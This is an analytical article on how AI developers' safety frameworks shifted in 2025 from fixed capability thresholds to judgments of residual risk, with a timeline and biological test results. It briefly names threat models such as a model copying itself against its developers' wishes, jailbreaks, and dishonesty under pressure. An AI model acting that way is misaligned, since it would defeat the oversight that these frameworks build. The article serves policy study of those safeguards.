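# Why frontier AI developers reframed capability triggers as risk judgments in 2025

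## Capability triggers and risk judgments as rules for deciding a release

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most frameworks cover a few dangers, mainly help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research so much that people can no longer supervise it. They also describe the developer's safeguards, which are measures against misuse, misbehaviour or theft of a model, such as refusal training, monitoring, access limits and security.

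The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. Anthropic (2023) published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023 and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined such a policy as one that states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR called this a first step and expected voluntary promises to fall short. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. On 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described a set of protocols that the company expected to revise heavily. Four days later, sixteen companies signed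 the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. Twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

A framework matters most when a company must decide whether to release a new model. Early frameworks based this decision mainly on a capability trigger, or capability threshold, which is a predefined level of dangerous ability that requires a set response once a model reaches it. During 2025, several developers began to rely more on a risk judgment, a decision on whether the likelihood and severity of harm from a model are acceptable given its safeguards and setting. Most kept their thresholds and added this judgment to them. There are four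 proposed explanations for the change: models had begun to reach the triggers, new laws were arriving, risk management specialists had criticised the frameworks, and the companies wanted more flexibility.

### How a capability trigger works

Anthropic's 2023 policy is the clearest example of capability triggers. It starts from threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic initially chose two, with input from biosecurity experts and ARC Evals: people could misuse a model, for instance to build a biological weapon, or a model could copy itself and act against its developers' intentions. Outsiders can read and dispute a threat model, but at this stage they have nothing to verify.

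The developer works out a threshold from the threat model. Dragan and colleagues write that researchers at Google DeepMind trace the paths to severe harm, then look for the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in one. The company calls this minimum a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Anthropic tied ASL-3, its stricter set of security and deployment protections, to a finding either that access to the model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that the model succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks related to self-replication.

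An outsider with access to the model could in principle repeat the self-replication test. The misuse threshold is harder to determine because the company decides what "substantially" means. This problem continued after the first version of the policy. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, noted that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds and had shared its list of worrying weapons capabilities only with selected organisations.

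Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months and whenever "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power, grew fourfold. It set the tests to give a warning with a sixfold margin before the level of concern, so that a model in training could not pass that level between tests. Testers were to ignore refusal training when classifying a model, because a thief could remove it for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train. Company staff run the tests and interpret the results. Anthropic promised to publish the results after release "where possible", so outsiders can compare published scores with any numerical thresholds.

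The final step is the response, which the developer has fixed in advance. If the protections for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not, it would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, staff would write a better one and amend the policy before training resumed; otherwise training would stay on hold until the protections were in place. A designated Responsible Scaling Officer had to ensure this happened and report each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board. Outsiders can see whether a company announces stricter protections with a release, but they cannot see a pause in training unless the company discloses it.

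Even this design requires some judgment. Somebody has to decide whether a test was too cautious. And before Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model, expert testers had to attack it with its safeguards running and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it. The rule is still a trigger because once a model crosses the threshold, the developer must respond and has little choice about how.

### How a risk judgment works

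*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows international standards in defining risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. A risk judgment therefore requires an estimate of how probable the harm is once people can use the model. Developers reach this estimate in stages, which OpenAI's 2025 framework illustrates.

The process starts with inherent risk, the risk a model would pose with no safeguards. OpenAI's staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, then decides whether the model has reached High capability, which calls for safeguards before release, or Critical capability, which also calls for them during development. This step still relies on a capability threshold, as does Google DeepMind's *Frontier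 Safety Framework* (2025), which treats a model below every CCL as acceptable without further argument. OpenAI commits to publishing its capability results for major releases, and up to this point outsiders can follow the process about as well as they could under a trigger.

Staff then list the ways the harm could occur in the planned release, match each to one or more safeguards, and choose a measure of how well each safeguard must work. For a model above the High threshold, OpenAI will publish information about these safeguards, though it may redact or summarise that information. OpenAI may also let outside specialists attack the safeguards, but only if it thinks the release warrants this and good testers are available.

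OpenAI's staff assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, in a Safeguards Report. Google DeepMind uses a safety case at the same stage. This is a structured, reviewable argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company says it may cover how well refusals stand up to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards), how likely people are to attempt misuse, how widely the model will be available, and what other public models already offer. Google DeepMind concedes that such assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An outsider could test the claim about jailbreaks, but the likelihood of attempted misuse is harder to check because it depends on the intentions of people unknown to both the company and its critics.

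In the last stage, acceptance, the developer compares the residual risk with its risk acceptance criteria, the stated tests for whether a risk is low enough to proceed. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI's criterion is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. By contrast, Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Because "sufficiently" has no fixed value, readers of OpenAI's published reasoning can check that the company gave reasons but cannot show that it reached the wrong answer.

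Developers can also judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other available models and tools already make possible. This judgment depends on the baseline. In 2023 Anthropic compared its models with a world without advanced AI. It excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, reasoning that a rival's dangerous release would not make its own acceptable. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes them. Koessler and colleagues saw a danger in also counting the systems that competitors are expected to release, because each company could then behave recklessly on the ground that the others will.

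The two rules overlapped from the start. OpenAI's first framework had staff score each model before and after safeguards, and allowed release only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. This limited the risk that remained after safeguards, although OpenAI defined the levels by what the model could do. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to go ahead only if residual risks stayed below their thresholds, which they could define by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Anthropic had the firmest trigger, but even its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) later described the company's original promise as one to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The 2025 change was therefore a shift in emphasis, in which developers wrote down an acceptability test that had mostly been implicit in the thresholds and applied it to each release.

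Outsiders also had difficulty with frameworks built on triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them and found their commitments so vague that readers could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had complied.

### Why capability stands in for risk

The argument for basing a release rule on capability, when the underlying concern is harm, is that dangerous capability is a precondition of the harm and developers know how to test for it. A model that helps chemists find medicines may also help a terrorist find toxins, while a model that can do neither is of little use to the terrorist. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, states that the early frameworks rest on the presumption that, without protective measures, certain levels of capability pose an unacceptable risk.

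Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's safety body, acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to catastrophe and seldom asked how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than the danger warrants.

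Estimating the risk directly is much harder. AI has produced few serious incidents to count, and the worst outcomes are rare by nature. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about would-be attackers and weak points in society's defences. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues advised companies to use risk estimates to inform their decisions but to rely mainly on capability thresholds.

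They also noted that a company that fixes its risk limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But the limit also gives the company a motive to produce a low estimate of the risk, and the estimate is uncertain enough that the company could skew it.

### An invented example

The figures here are made up, to show where the two rules part company. Suppose a developer worries about one kind of biological attack and reckons as follows:

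expected successful attacks a year = attempts × chance of getting past safeguards × chance of success

Two hypothetical models, A and B, have crossed the same biological threshold. People try to use each one for an attack 100 times a year, and an attempt that gets past the safeguards has a 1% chance of succeeding. Without safeguards, either model would lead to 100 × 1 × 0.01 = 1 expected attack a year, which is its inherent risk. Model A's safeguards let 2% of attempts through, so its residual risk is 100 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years. Model B's safeguards let 20% through, so its residual risk is 0.2 attacks a year, or one every five years.

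Under a capability trigger, models A and B both cross the threshold, so the developer must apply the same protections to both and has met its commitment once those are running. (A trigger whose fixed response includes a demanding test of the safeguards, as Anthropic's did, would be closer to a risk judgment.) Under a risk judgment, a developer that accepts up to 0.05 expected attacks a year may release A but must delay B.

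The developer could instead apply the same limit to marginal risk. If three quarters of the attacks would have happened anyway, with other models and tools, Model A adds 0.005 attacks a year and Model B adds 0.05, which is just within the limit. The developer could then release B without improving its safeguards.

The weak point is the figure of 100 attempts, which nobody can look up. If the number could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, A's residual risk ranges from 0.002 to 0.2 attacks a year, or from one in 500 years to one in five. At the top of that range, A looks as dangerous as B did at the start. A stays within the limit of 0.05 only if there are no more than 250 attempts. An outside tester could spend months on A's safeguards, confirm the 2% figure, and still be unable to say whether the developer judged rightly. If the chance of success could also be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the estimate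 for A ranges from 0.0002 to 2 attacks a year, a ten-thousandfold spread.

Checking a model against a capability threshold requires none of these guesses. But whoever chose the threshold had to make them or assume the answers without examining them, because a level of ability is only worth guarding against if somebody is likely to use it.

### Four tests for the explanations

Each of the four explanations is plausible enough that a story can be told for it. Four tests make the stories easier to compare.

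One test of an explanation is whether the cause came before the developer rewrote its triggers. The relevant date is when the developer could foresee the cause, which may be well before it took effect. In January 2025, for example, Pistillo was already quoting a draft of the European Union's code of practice that asked companies to define the tiers at which risk would be unacceptable without mitigation. Timing can rule out an explanation but does little to establish one, because many things happened in AI before any given revision.

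Another test is whether the new text reflects the supposed cause in its terms, structure or list of steps. A close match is good evidence of influence, but the influence may have come through a competitor. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's policy, and that it drew on Meta's framework in its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track.

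Another piece of evidence is whether the developer itself gave the proposed cause as a reason. Companies know things about their decisions that nobody else does, but they also have an interest in how those decisions look. A reason that does a company no credit therefore deserves more weight than one that flatters it. A company's failure to mention a cause proves little, especially when the proposed cause is a wish for flexibility.

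The last test compares developers that were exposed to the cause with those that were not. If only the exposed developers changed, the case for the cause is much stronger, but if the others changed too, it cannot be the whole explanation. This would be the most informative of the four tests if there were more developers to compare. There are only twelve published frameworks, and the three companies that wrote the earliest ones faced most of the same pressures within the same few months.

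## What developers rewrote in 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind rewrote existing rules in 2025. Meta and xAI published their first frameworks that year, and Anthropic edited its policy twice without changing how it decides on a release. A company can adopt new vocabulary and still make the same decisions, so the useful comparison is between the conditions a model had to meet before release under the old text and the new one.

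### OpenAI drops the score after safeguards

OpenAI's December 2023 framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided. Each category had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI called them risk levels but defined them by what a model could do. It rated a model medium for CBRN weapons if the model gave existing experts "meaningfully improved assistance" with a known threat, and high if the model's help enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a threat. In the next column, headed "Rationale for threshold", OpenAI explained why each ability was dangerous.

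OpenAI staff were to run the same tests twice. The first run used versions of the model without safeguards, including some fine-tuned for misuse, and the score determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft. The second run used the model with its safeguards, and that score determined whether OpenAI could release it: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." If a model still scored critical with safeguards, OpenAI could not develop it further. OpenAI illustrated the scoring with a template of invented results, in which a model completes some online freelance jobs before mitigation and none afterwards, and its autonomy score falls from medium to low. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) repeats the release rule, so it was still in force on 7 February 2025, less than ten weeks before the rewrite.

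In the version of 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed the second score. It now places its thresholds at levels of capability "associated with meaningful increases in risk of severe harm". High capability is enough to significantly increase an existing danger, while Critical capability could create a danger of a new kind. OpenAI also gave capability, risk and response a column each. For biological and chemical weapons at the High level, the entries are roughly as follows:

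- The capability is help that lets a novice create a known threat, beyond what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021.
- The risk is that terrorist attacks by non-state groups become much more likely and more frequent.
- The response is a set standard of security, and of safeguards against misuse before external release.

A model with High capability needs a Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group uses to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group may also consider what other companies have released. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the group's task as advising leadership on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". Leadership's listed duties now include "accepting any residual risks". That phrase was not in the 2023 text, although leadership already had the final decision then.

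OpenAI's change log suggests that the company separated capability from risk, which it had previously conflated, rather than shifting its focus towards risk. OpenAI presents the revision as clarifying how capabilities, risks and safeguards relate, and calls its earlier practice of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach".

A hypothetical model that can coach a novice through making a known pathogen illustrates the flaw. Under the 2023 rule, staff would have scored it high, trained it to refuse, asked the same questions again and found that it hardly answered. The score would have dropped, and OpenAI could have released the model. But the second run shows only how the model responds to the testers' prompts, and an attacker may find better ones. OpenAI told testers to look for the worst known case in the second run too, which narrows this gap but doesn't close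 it. The score also doesn't reflect safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring users and banning offenders, because these don't change the model's answers. In the 2023 text, OpenAI suggested that limiting access to trusted parties might count as an effective mitigation, although rerunning a capability test could not measure its effect.

Under the 2025 rule, a model rated High capability keeps that rating whatever safeguards OpenAI adds. Staff have to argue that the safeguards will work, for example because the model resists jailbreaks, monitors will catch misuse in time, or the people with access can be trusted. As OpenAI puts it, "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

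Much of the reasoning about risk was already present in 2023. The old "rationale" column covers much of the same material as the new column on associated risk, and the High threshold for biological weapons still concerns help for people with basic training. The cybersecurity threshold changed more. In 2023 it described what a model could do, such as develop working attacks on well-defended targets without human help. The 2025 version adds an effect, removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and gives automated attacks as examples.

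The release condition, however, did change in substance. OpenAI says it removed the terms "low" and "medium" because they had no operational role. That reason is defensible, since "medium or below" meant the same as "not high", but "not high" still limited what OpenAI could release. Under the earlier rule, a released model with its safeguards on was not supposed to enable a person with basic training to make a CBRN weapon. An outsider who got that much help from the public version would have had good evidence that OpenAI had broken its rule. The 2025 text has no equivalent limit. If the same outsider reported a failed safeguard, OpenAI could reply that monitoring or account bans still kept the overall risk low enough.

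OpenAI replaced a limit on what the safeguarded model could do with a judgment about the whole release, but it kept a firm trigger at the top of the scale. If a model reaches Critical capability in any category, the prescribed response is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

### Google DeepMind writes down what it will accept

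Google DeepMind's framework included a risk judgment before the September rewrite. Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, required the company to test its models against an "alert threshold" set to give warning before they reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). For a model that reached a misuse CCL, staff had to write a safety case that considered factors such as the likelihood and consequences of misuse. A corporate governance body had to find the case adequate before general release. Version 1.0 had required a similar process only at one level of protection, and version 2.0 extended it to every misuse CCL. Google DeepMind's accompanying post, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), already required a safety case to show how the company had reduced severe risks to "an acceptable level".

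Version 2.0 did not say how to recognise an acceptable level of risk. Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, has a section headed "Summary of Risk Acceptance Criteria". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of a more detailed account of how the company assesses risk.

Google DeepMind sets two conditions for a model that has reached a misuse CCL. Before external release, safeguards must have lowered the danger to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk". For both release and further development, security must meet the level recommended for that CCL, unless the company judges another level adequate. For models that can greatly speed up AI research, the safeguards condition also applies to large-scale use inside the company.

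The wording makes these conditions less definite than the heading suggests. Google DeepMind introduces them with "for example", which leaves room to accept a risk on other grounds. The requirement is also nearly circular, because staff must reduce the risk to a level proportionate to the risk. It probably means that a greater danger calls for stronger safeguards, but it doesn't specify how strong they must be.

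The company also rewrote the CCLs themselves, which is a more fundamental change than the list of criteria. Several of the new definitions depend on "uplift", meaning how much more likely a person is to cause harm with the model than without it.

| Danger | Version 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Version 3.0, 22 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | The model significantly assists an actor with few resources, with "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | The model gives actors with low to medium resources uplift, "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" |
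| High-impact cyberattacks | The model's help cuts the cost or resources needed by "an order of magnitude or more" | The model gives enough uplift "for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Acceleration of AI research | AI progress speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 | AI progress speeds up substantially compared with "historical rates" |

The February definition for CBRN weapons concerned a person's ability. The September one concerns expected harm, which in statistics means the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possibilities. Google DeepMind measures the increase against a world without generative AI, so the quantity in the definition is:

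additional expected harm = expected harm with the model − expected harm without generative AI

Expected harm can change while a model's abilities stay the same. In the invented example of models A and B, halving the number of people who attempt an attack would halve the expected harm without changing either model's abilities. Taken literally, the September definition requires staff to guess how many people want to cause harm before they can say whether a model has crossed the threshold.

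In practice, this may involve less guesswork. The CBRN definition refers to "reference scenarios", and the company says it has developed specific scenarios for each danger. If a scenario sets the attackers' number, skills and aims in advance, staff can test whether the model helps in that scenario and take the harm from the scenario itself. The framework does not include the scenarios, so outsiders cannot see their assumptions. Google DeepMind still describes its framework as "built around capability thresholds", the phrase it used in February. The framework is still structured that way, but its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks now include an estimate of risk.

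In a note at the end of the acceptance criteria, Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It says that proportionality is "central" to deciding whether a safeguard has done enough, and that staff should assess safeguards holistically, "balancing safety with innovation". The company had already cited harm to innovation in February, when it recommended fairly modest security against the theft of some dangerous models. The September note applies the same balancing to deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

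Google DeepMind also changed its stated response to insufficient safeguards. In February, it wrote that this response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". It removed that sentence from version 3.0 and instead says it will release a model externally only after the responsible internal body finds the safety case adequate. A model with an inadequate case should therefore stay inside the company, where development can continue if its security is good enough.

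### Meta starts from the outcome

Meta published its first framework, the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), on 3 February, ten weeks before OpenAI's rewrite, and built it around outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum treats such "outcome-based thresholds" as a separate approach from capability thresholds.

Meta begins with a short list of catastrophes to prevent, including a fully automated break-in to a large company's well-protected computer network and the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Staff and outside experts then write threat scenarios describing how someone might use a model to cause one of these catastrophes, and identify the capabilities each scenario would require. Testers first check whether a model has enough of those capabilities. If it does, Meta then assesses whether the model could make the scenario possible.

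Capability tests therefore serve as a screen, and the thresholds depend on what the model would contribute to the scenario. Meta has three of them:

- A moderate model would not provide significant uplift towards any threat scenario, and Meta may release it.
- A high model would provide significant uplift but would not be enough to carry out a scenario. Meta will not release it until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
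- A critical model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, in a way that Meta cannot mitigate for the planned release. Meta stops developing it.

Meta's framework uses the phrase "uniquely enable" to determine when Meta stops developing a model. Meta defines it to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means a model cannot reach the critical threshold if an attacker could manage with some other tool. The decision to release depends mostly on the lower test of significant uplift, which Meta measures against people who already have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

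Meta says its approach avoids "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone". The approach also relies heavily on internal judgment. Meta says the science of testing does not yet provide definite numerical measures of uplift, so experts deliberate and senior managers approve the result. Meta can even revise the critical threshold while applying it. If a model appears to uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, the company pauses development and looks for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it finds some, it adds new scenarios to the framework and tests the model again, which may lower the model's rating from critical to high.

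Before a release, a leadership team at Meta reviews the residual risk and can approve the model, call for more testing or require further safeguards. For models below the critical threshold, Meta also weighs the benefits. This is a full risk judgment, and it was already part of Meta's first framework.

Meta's (2025) post announcing the framework has a second date, 14 July 2025, which is probably when version 1.1 appeared. Meta still called that version the "first iteration", so the changes were presumably small. A later version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", a standard a model can meet even when other tools would also work.

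### xAI sets pass marks for behaviour

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, used the vocabulary of risk for something rather different. In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft *Risk Management Framework* for future models. Its thresholds were placeholders attached to existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, for instance, the draft had "X%", with 65% as an example, and noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 82.2%. Safeguards would be adequate "only if" the model's results stayed within the thresholds.

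The finished framework from xAI (2025), dated 20 August, sets two numerical limits, which the company calls "risk acceptance criteria". The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

These are pass marks for a model's behaviour. They don't measure how dangerous its underlying abilities are or how likely anyone is to come to harm. A model that answers 4% of restricted questions meets the first criterion even if those questions are the most dangerous. But a pass mark is easier to check than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize". Outsiders can run MASK themselves, although the restricted questions come from an internal test that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

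The August text also lacks the sentence with "only if". xAI now says that the need for certain safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results and that it will balance various factors when deciding on a release. In both versions, xAI allows that the benefits of a release may outweigh a risk that a benchmark identifies. On 31 December, xAI (2025) reissued the policy as a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*.

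### Anthropic keeps its triggers and adds more

Anthropic, by contrast, kept its capability thresholds and divided them more finely in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 31 March 2025. According to its update log, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop CBRN weapons. It also split its AI research threshold in two, with one for models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and another for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The company set separate safeguards for each and committed to re-examining its thresholds whenever it adopted stricter protections.

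Version 2.2 followed on 14 May and changed a footnote about the ASL-3 standard for protecting models from theft. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer required protection against a skilled employee acting alone. This made the response somewhat less demanding but left the trigger unchanged. A company can therefore loosen a trigger-based policy without turning to risk judgments.

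Anthropic's March and May texts both repeat the 2024 wording about keeping risks "below acceptable levels". That phrase stated the policy's purpose, and the thresholds and protections were the means of achieving it. Anthropic did not replace those means by asking its staff to decide what counted as acceptable for each release. It comprehensively rewrote the policy in version 3.0, in February 2026.

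### The order of events

Four of the 2025 documents appeared within eight days in early February, just before or at the start of the Paris summit, the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul. Later in the year, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California also enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. METR refers to both in its December 2025 survey.

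| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | Published its first framework, with thresholds based on outcomes |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Published version 2.0, extending safety cases to all misuse CCLs |
| 7 February 2025 | OpenAI | Restated its 2023 rule that a model must score "medium" or below after safeguards |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI | Released a draft with placeholder benchmark scores |
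| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Subdivided its capability thresholds in version 2.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Replaced the score after safeguards with a Safeguards Report and a judgment on residual risk |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 |
| 10 July 2025 | European Commission | Published the EU code of practice; the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August |
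| 14 July 2025 | Meta | Updated its announcement, probably for version 1.1 |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI | Published its finished framework with two "risk acceptance criteria" |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added risk acceptance criteria and redefined its CCLs in version 3.0 |
| 29 September 2025 | California | Governor signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| 31 December 2025 | xAI | Reissued its policy under a new name |
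| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrote its policy in version 3.0 |

OpenAI changed its release rule almost three months before the final EU code appeared, although drafts were already circulating. xAI and Google DeepMind introduced the term "risk acceptance criteria", which is similar to language in the code, after the final version appeared.

### How far "reframed" is accurate

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reframed one part of their frameworks, the decision about a model that has already crossed a capability threshold. Both companies now present that decision as a judgment on the remaining risk. They kept capability triggers, since a model must still reach a threshold before the new judgment applies. A model below OpenAI's High level, for example, needs no special case for its safeguards under either the old rule or the new one.

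Both companies already considered the risk remaining after safeguards, so the substantive changes were narrower. OpenAI dropped its limit on what a model could do with safeguards in place, and Google DeepMind moved an estimate of expected harm into the definition of some thresholds.

The word "reframed" fits the other three developers poorly. Meta's framework was outcome-based from the beginning, so Meta did not change its approach, though it may have influenced the others. Anthropic added triggers. xAI did change its text between February and August, but it used the term "risk acceptance criteria" for test scores.

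The developers that adopted the language of acceptable risk did not agree on what it meant. METR's *Common Elements* (2025) noted in its March edition that there was "no consensus or clear framework" for deciding what counts as an acceptable level. During the rest of the year, none of the five frameworks stated what probability of severe harm the company would tolerate. The new texts instead specify who makes the judgment and what evidence that person or committee should consider.

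OpenAI's change also had no practical effect at first. In April 2025 the company wrote that even its most advanced models, tested without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Its new release test therefore applied to none of its already released models when it was published.

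## Models reaching the biological and other capability triggers

Three months after publishing its new release test, OpenAI had a model to apply it to. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model that they could not confidently place below a biological threshold, and each relied on safeguards to justify the release. If developers rewrote the triggers because models were reaching them, the effect should be visible around these releases.

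### Why a passed trigger stops telling models apart

A capability test can decide a release on its own only when the model falls below the threshold. If a model cannot give a novice much help with a pathogen, it hardly matters how reliably it refuses or how many of its users mean harm. OpenAI described its position this way in April 2025, writing that "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy. It expected its systems to become capable of creating a meaningful risk of severe harm "soon", and said it would then need reliable safeguards.

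The same logic applied to dangers other than weapons. In October 2025, Anthropic finalised a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions of its own accord (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic called the report "not currently load-bearing" because it had already judged the model to be below its threshold for AI research, so its policy allowed the release with or without the report.

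Once a model passes a threshold, its successors will nearly always pass it too, because companies seldom replace a leading model with a weaker one. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability in July 2025. It classified the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way a month later and was still giving new models that rating in August 2026. Because these models all share the rating, it no longer helps OpenAI decide which of them is safe to release. Models A and B in the invented example had also both crossed the same threshold, and they differed only in the quality of their safeguards.

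A threshold remains useful after some models pass it. It still separates smaller models from larger ones. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 in May 2025 under its weaker ASL-2 protections because the smaller model had tested below the threshold. Higher thresholds also remained, such as OpenAI's Critical level, which no 2025 model had reached. A developer that wants to keep relying on triggers can add more at higher capability levels, as Anthropic did in March 2025. A company whose model reaches a threshold must therefore examine its safeguards, but it can keep using thresholds.

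### The first determinations

Anthropic had anticipated the first crossing. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, the company decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model, Claude Opus 4, whether or not that model turned out to need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets the threshold at substantial help for people with a basic scientific or technical education who are trying to acquire, make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 could provide such help, but it did not conclude that the model could. It said it might return to the weaker protections if further testing showed they were enough.

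The test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report that accompanied the release, explain the hesitation. Anthropic had set a line in advance for most of its tests, and Opus 4 landed on different sides of them:

- On two long virology tasks, a score under 50% would rule the threshold out and a score over 80% would count as reaching it. With five attempts at each, Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.
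- On 33 questions about biological weapons, the line was to match or beat experts on more than 80%, or 27 questions. Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7.
- On a multiple-choice virology test, the line was the average expert score of 22.1%. Opus 4 passed it, but so had Sonnet 3.7, so the result said little.
- Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, who questioned the model over three days, found substantially greater risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. They also found errors that would have stopped many attackers.

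Anthropic had no formula for combining these results, so its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive had to judge whether the trigger applied, even though the company's triggers were the firmest of any developer's.

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution, and wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together carry a model over it.

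Some of the improvements were small. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, all of which had beaten the average human score of 40%. It was better than OpenAI's other models at finding the fault in a laboratory protocol, but worse than the median expert. Biosecurity researchers at SecureBio found a clearer difference on ten hard questions that required an exhaustive search of the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside specialists thought that the agent would mostly help people who already had laboratory experience, and that its mistakes could still set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

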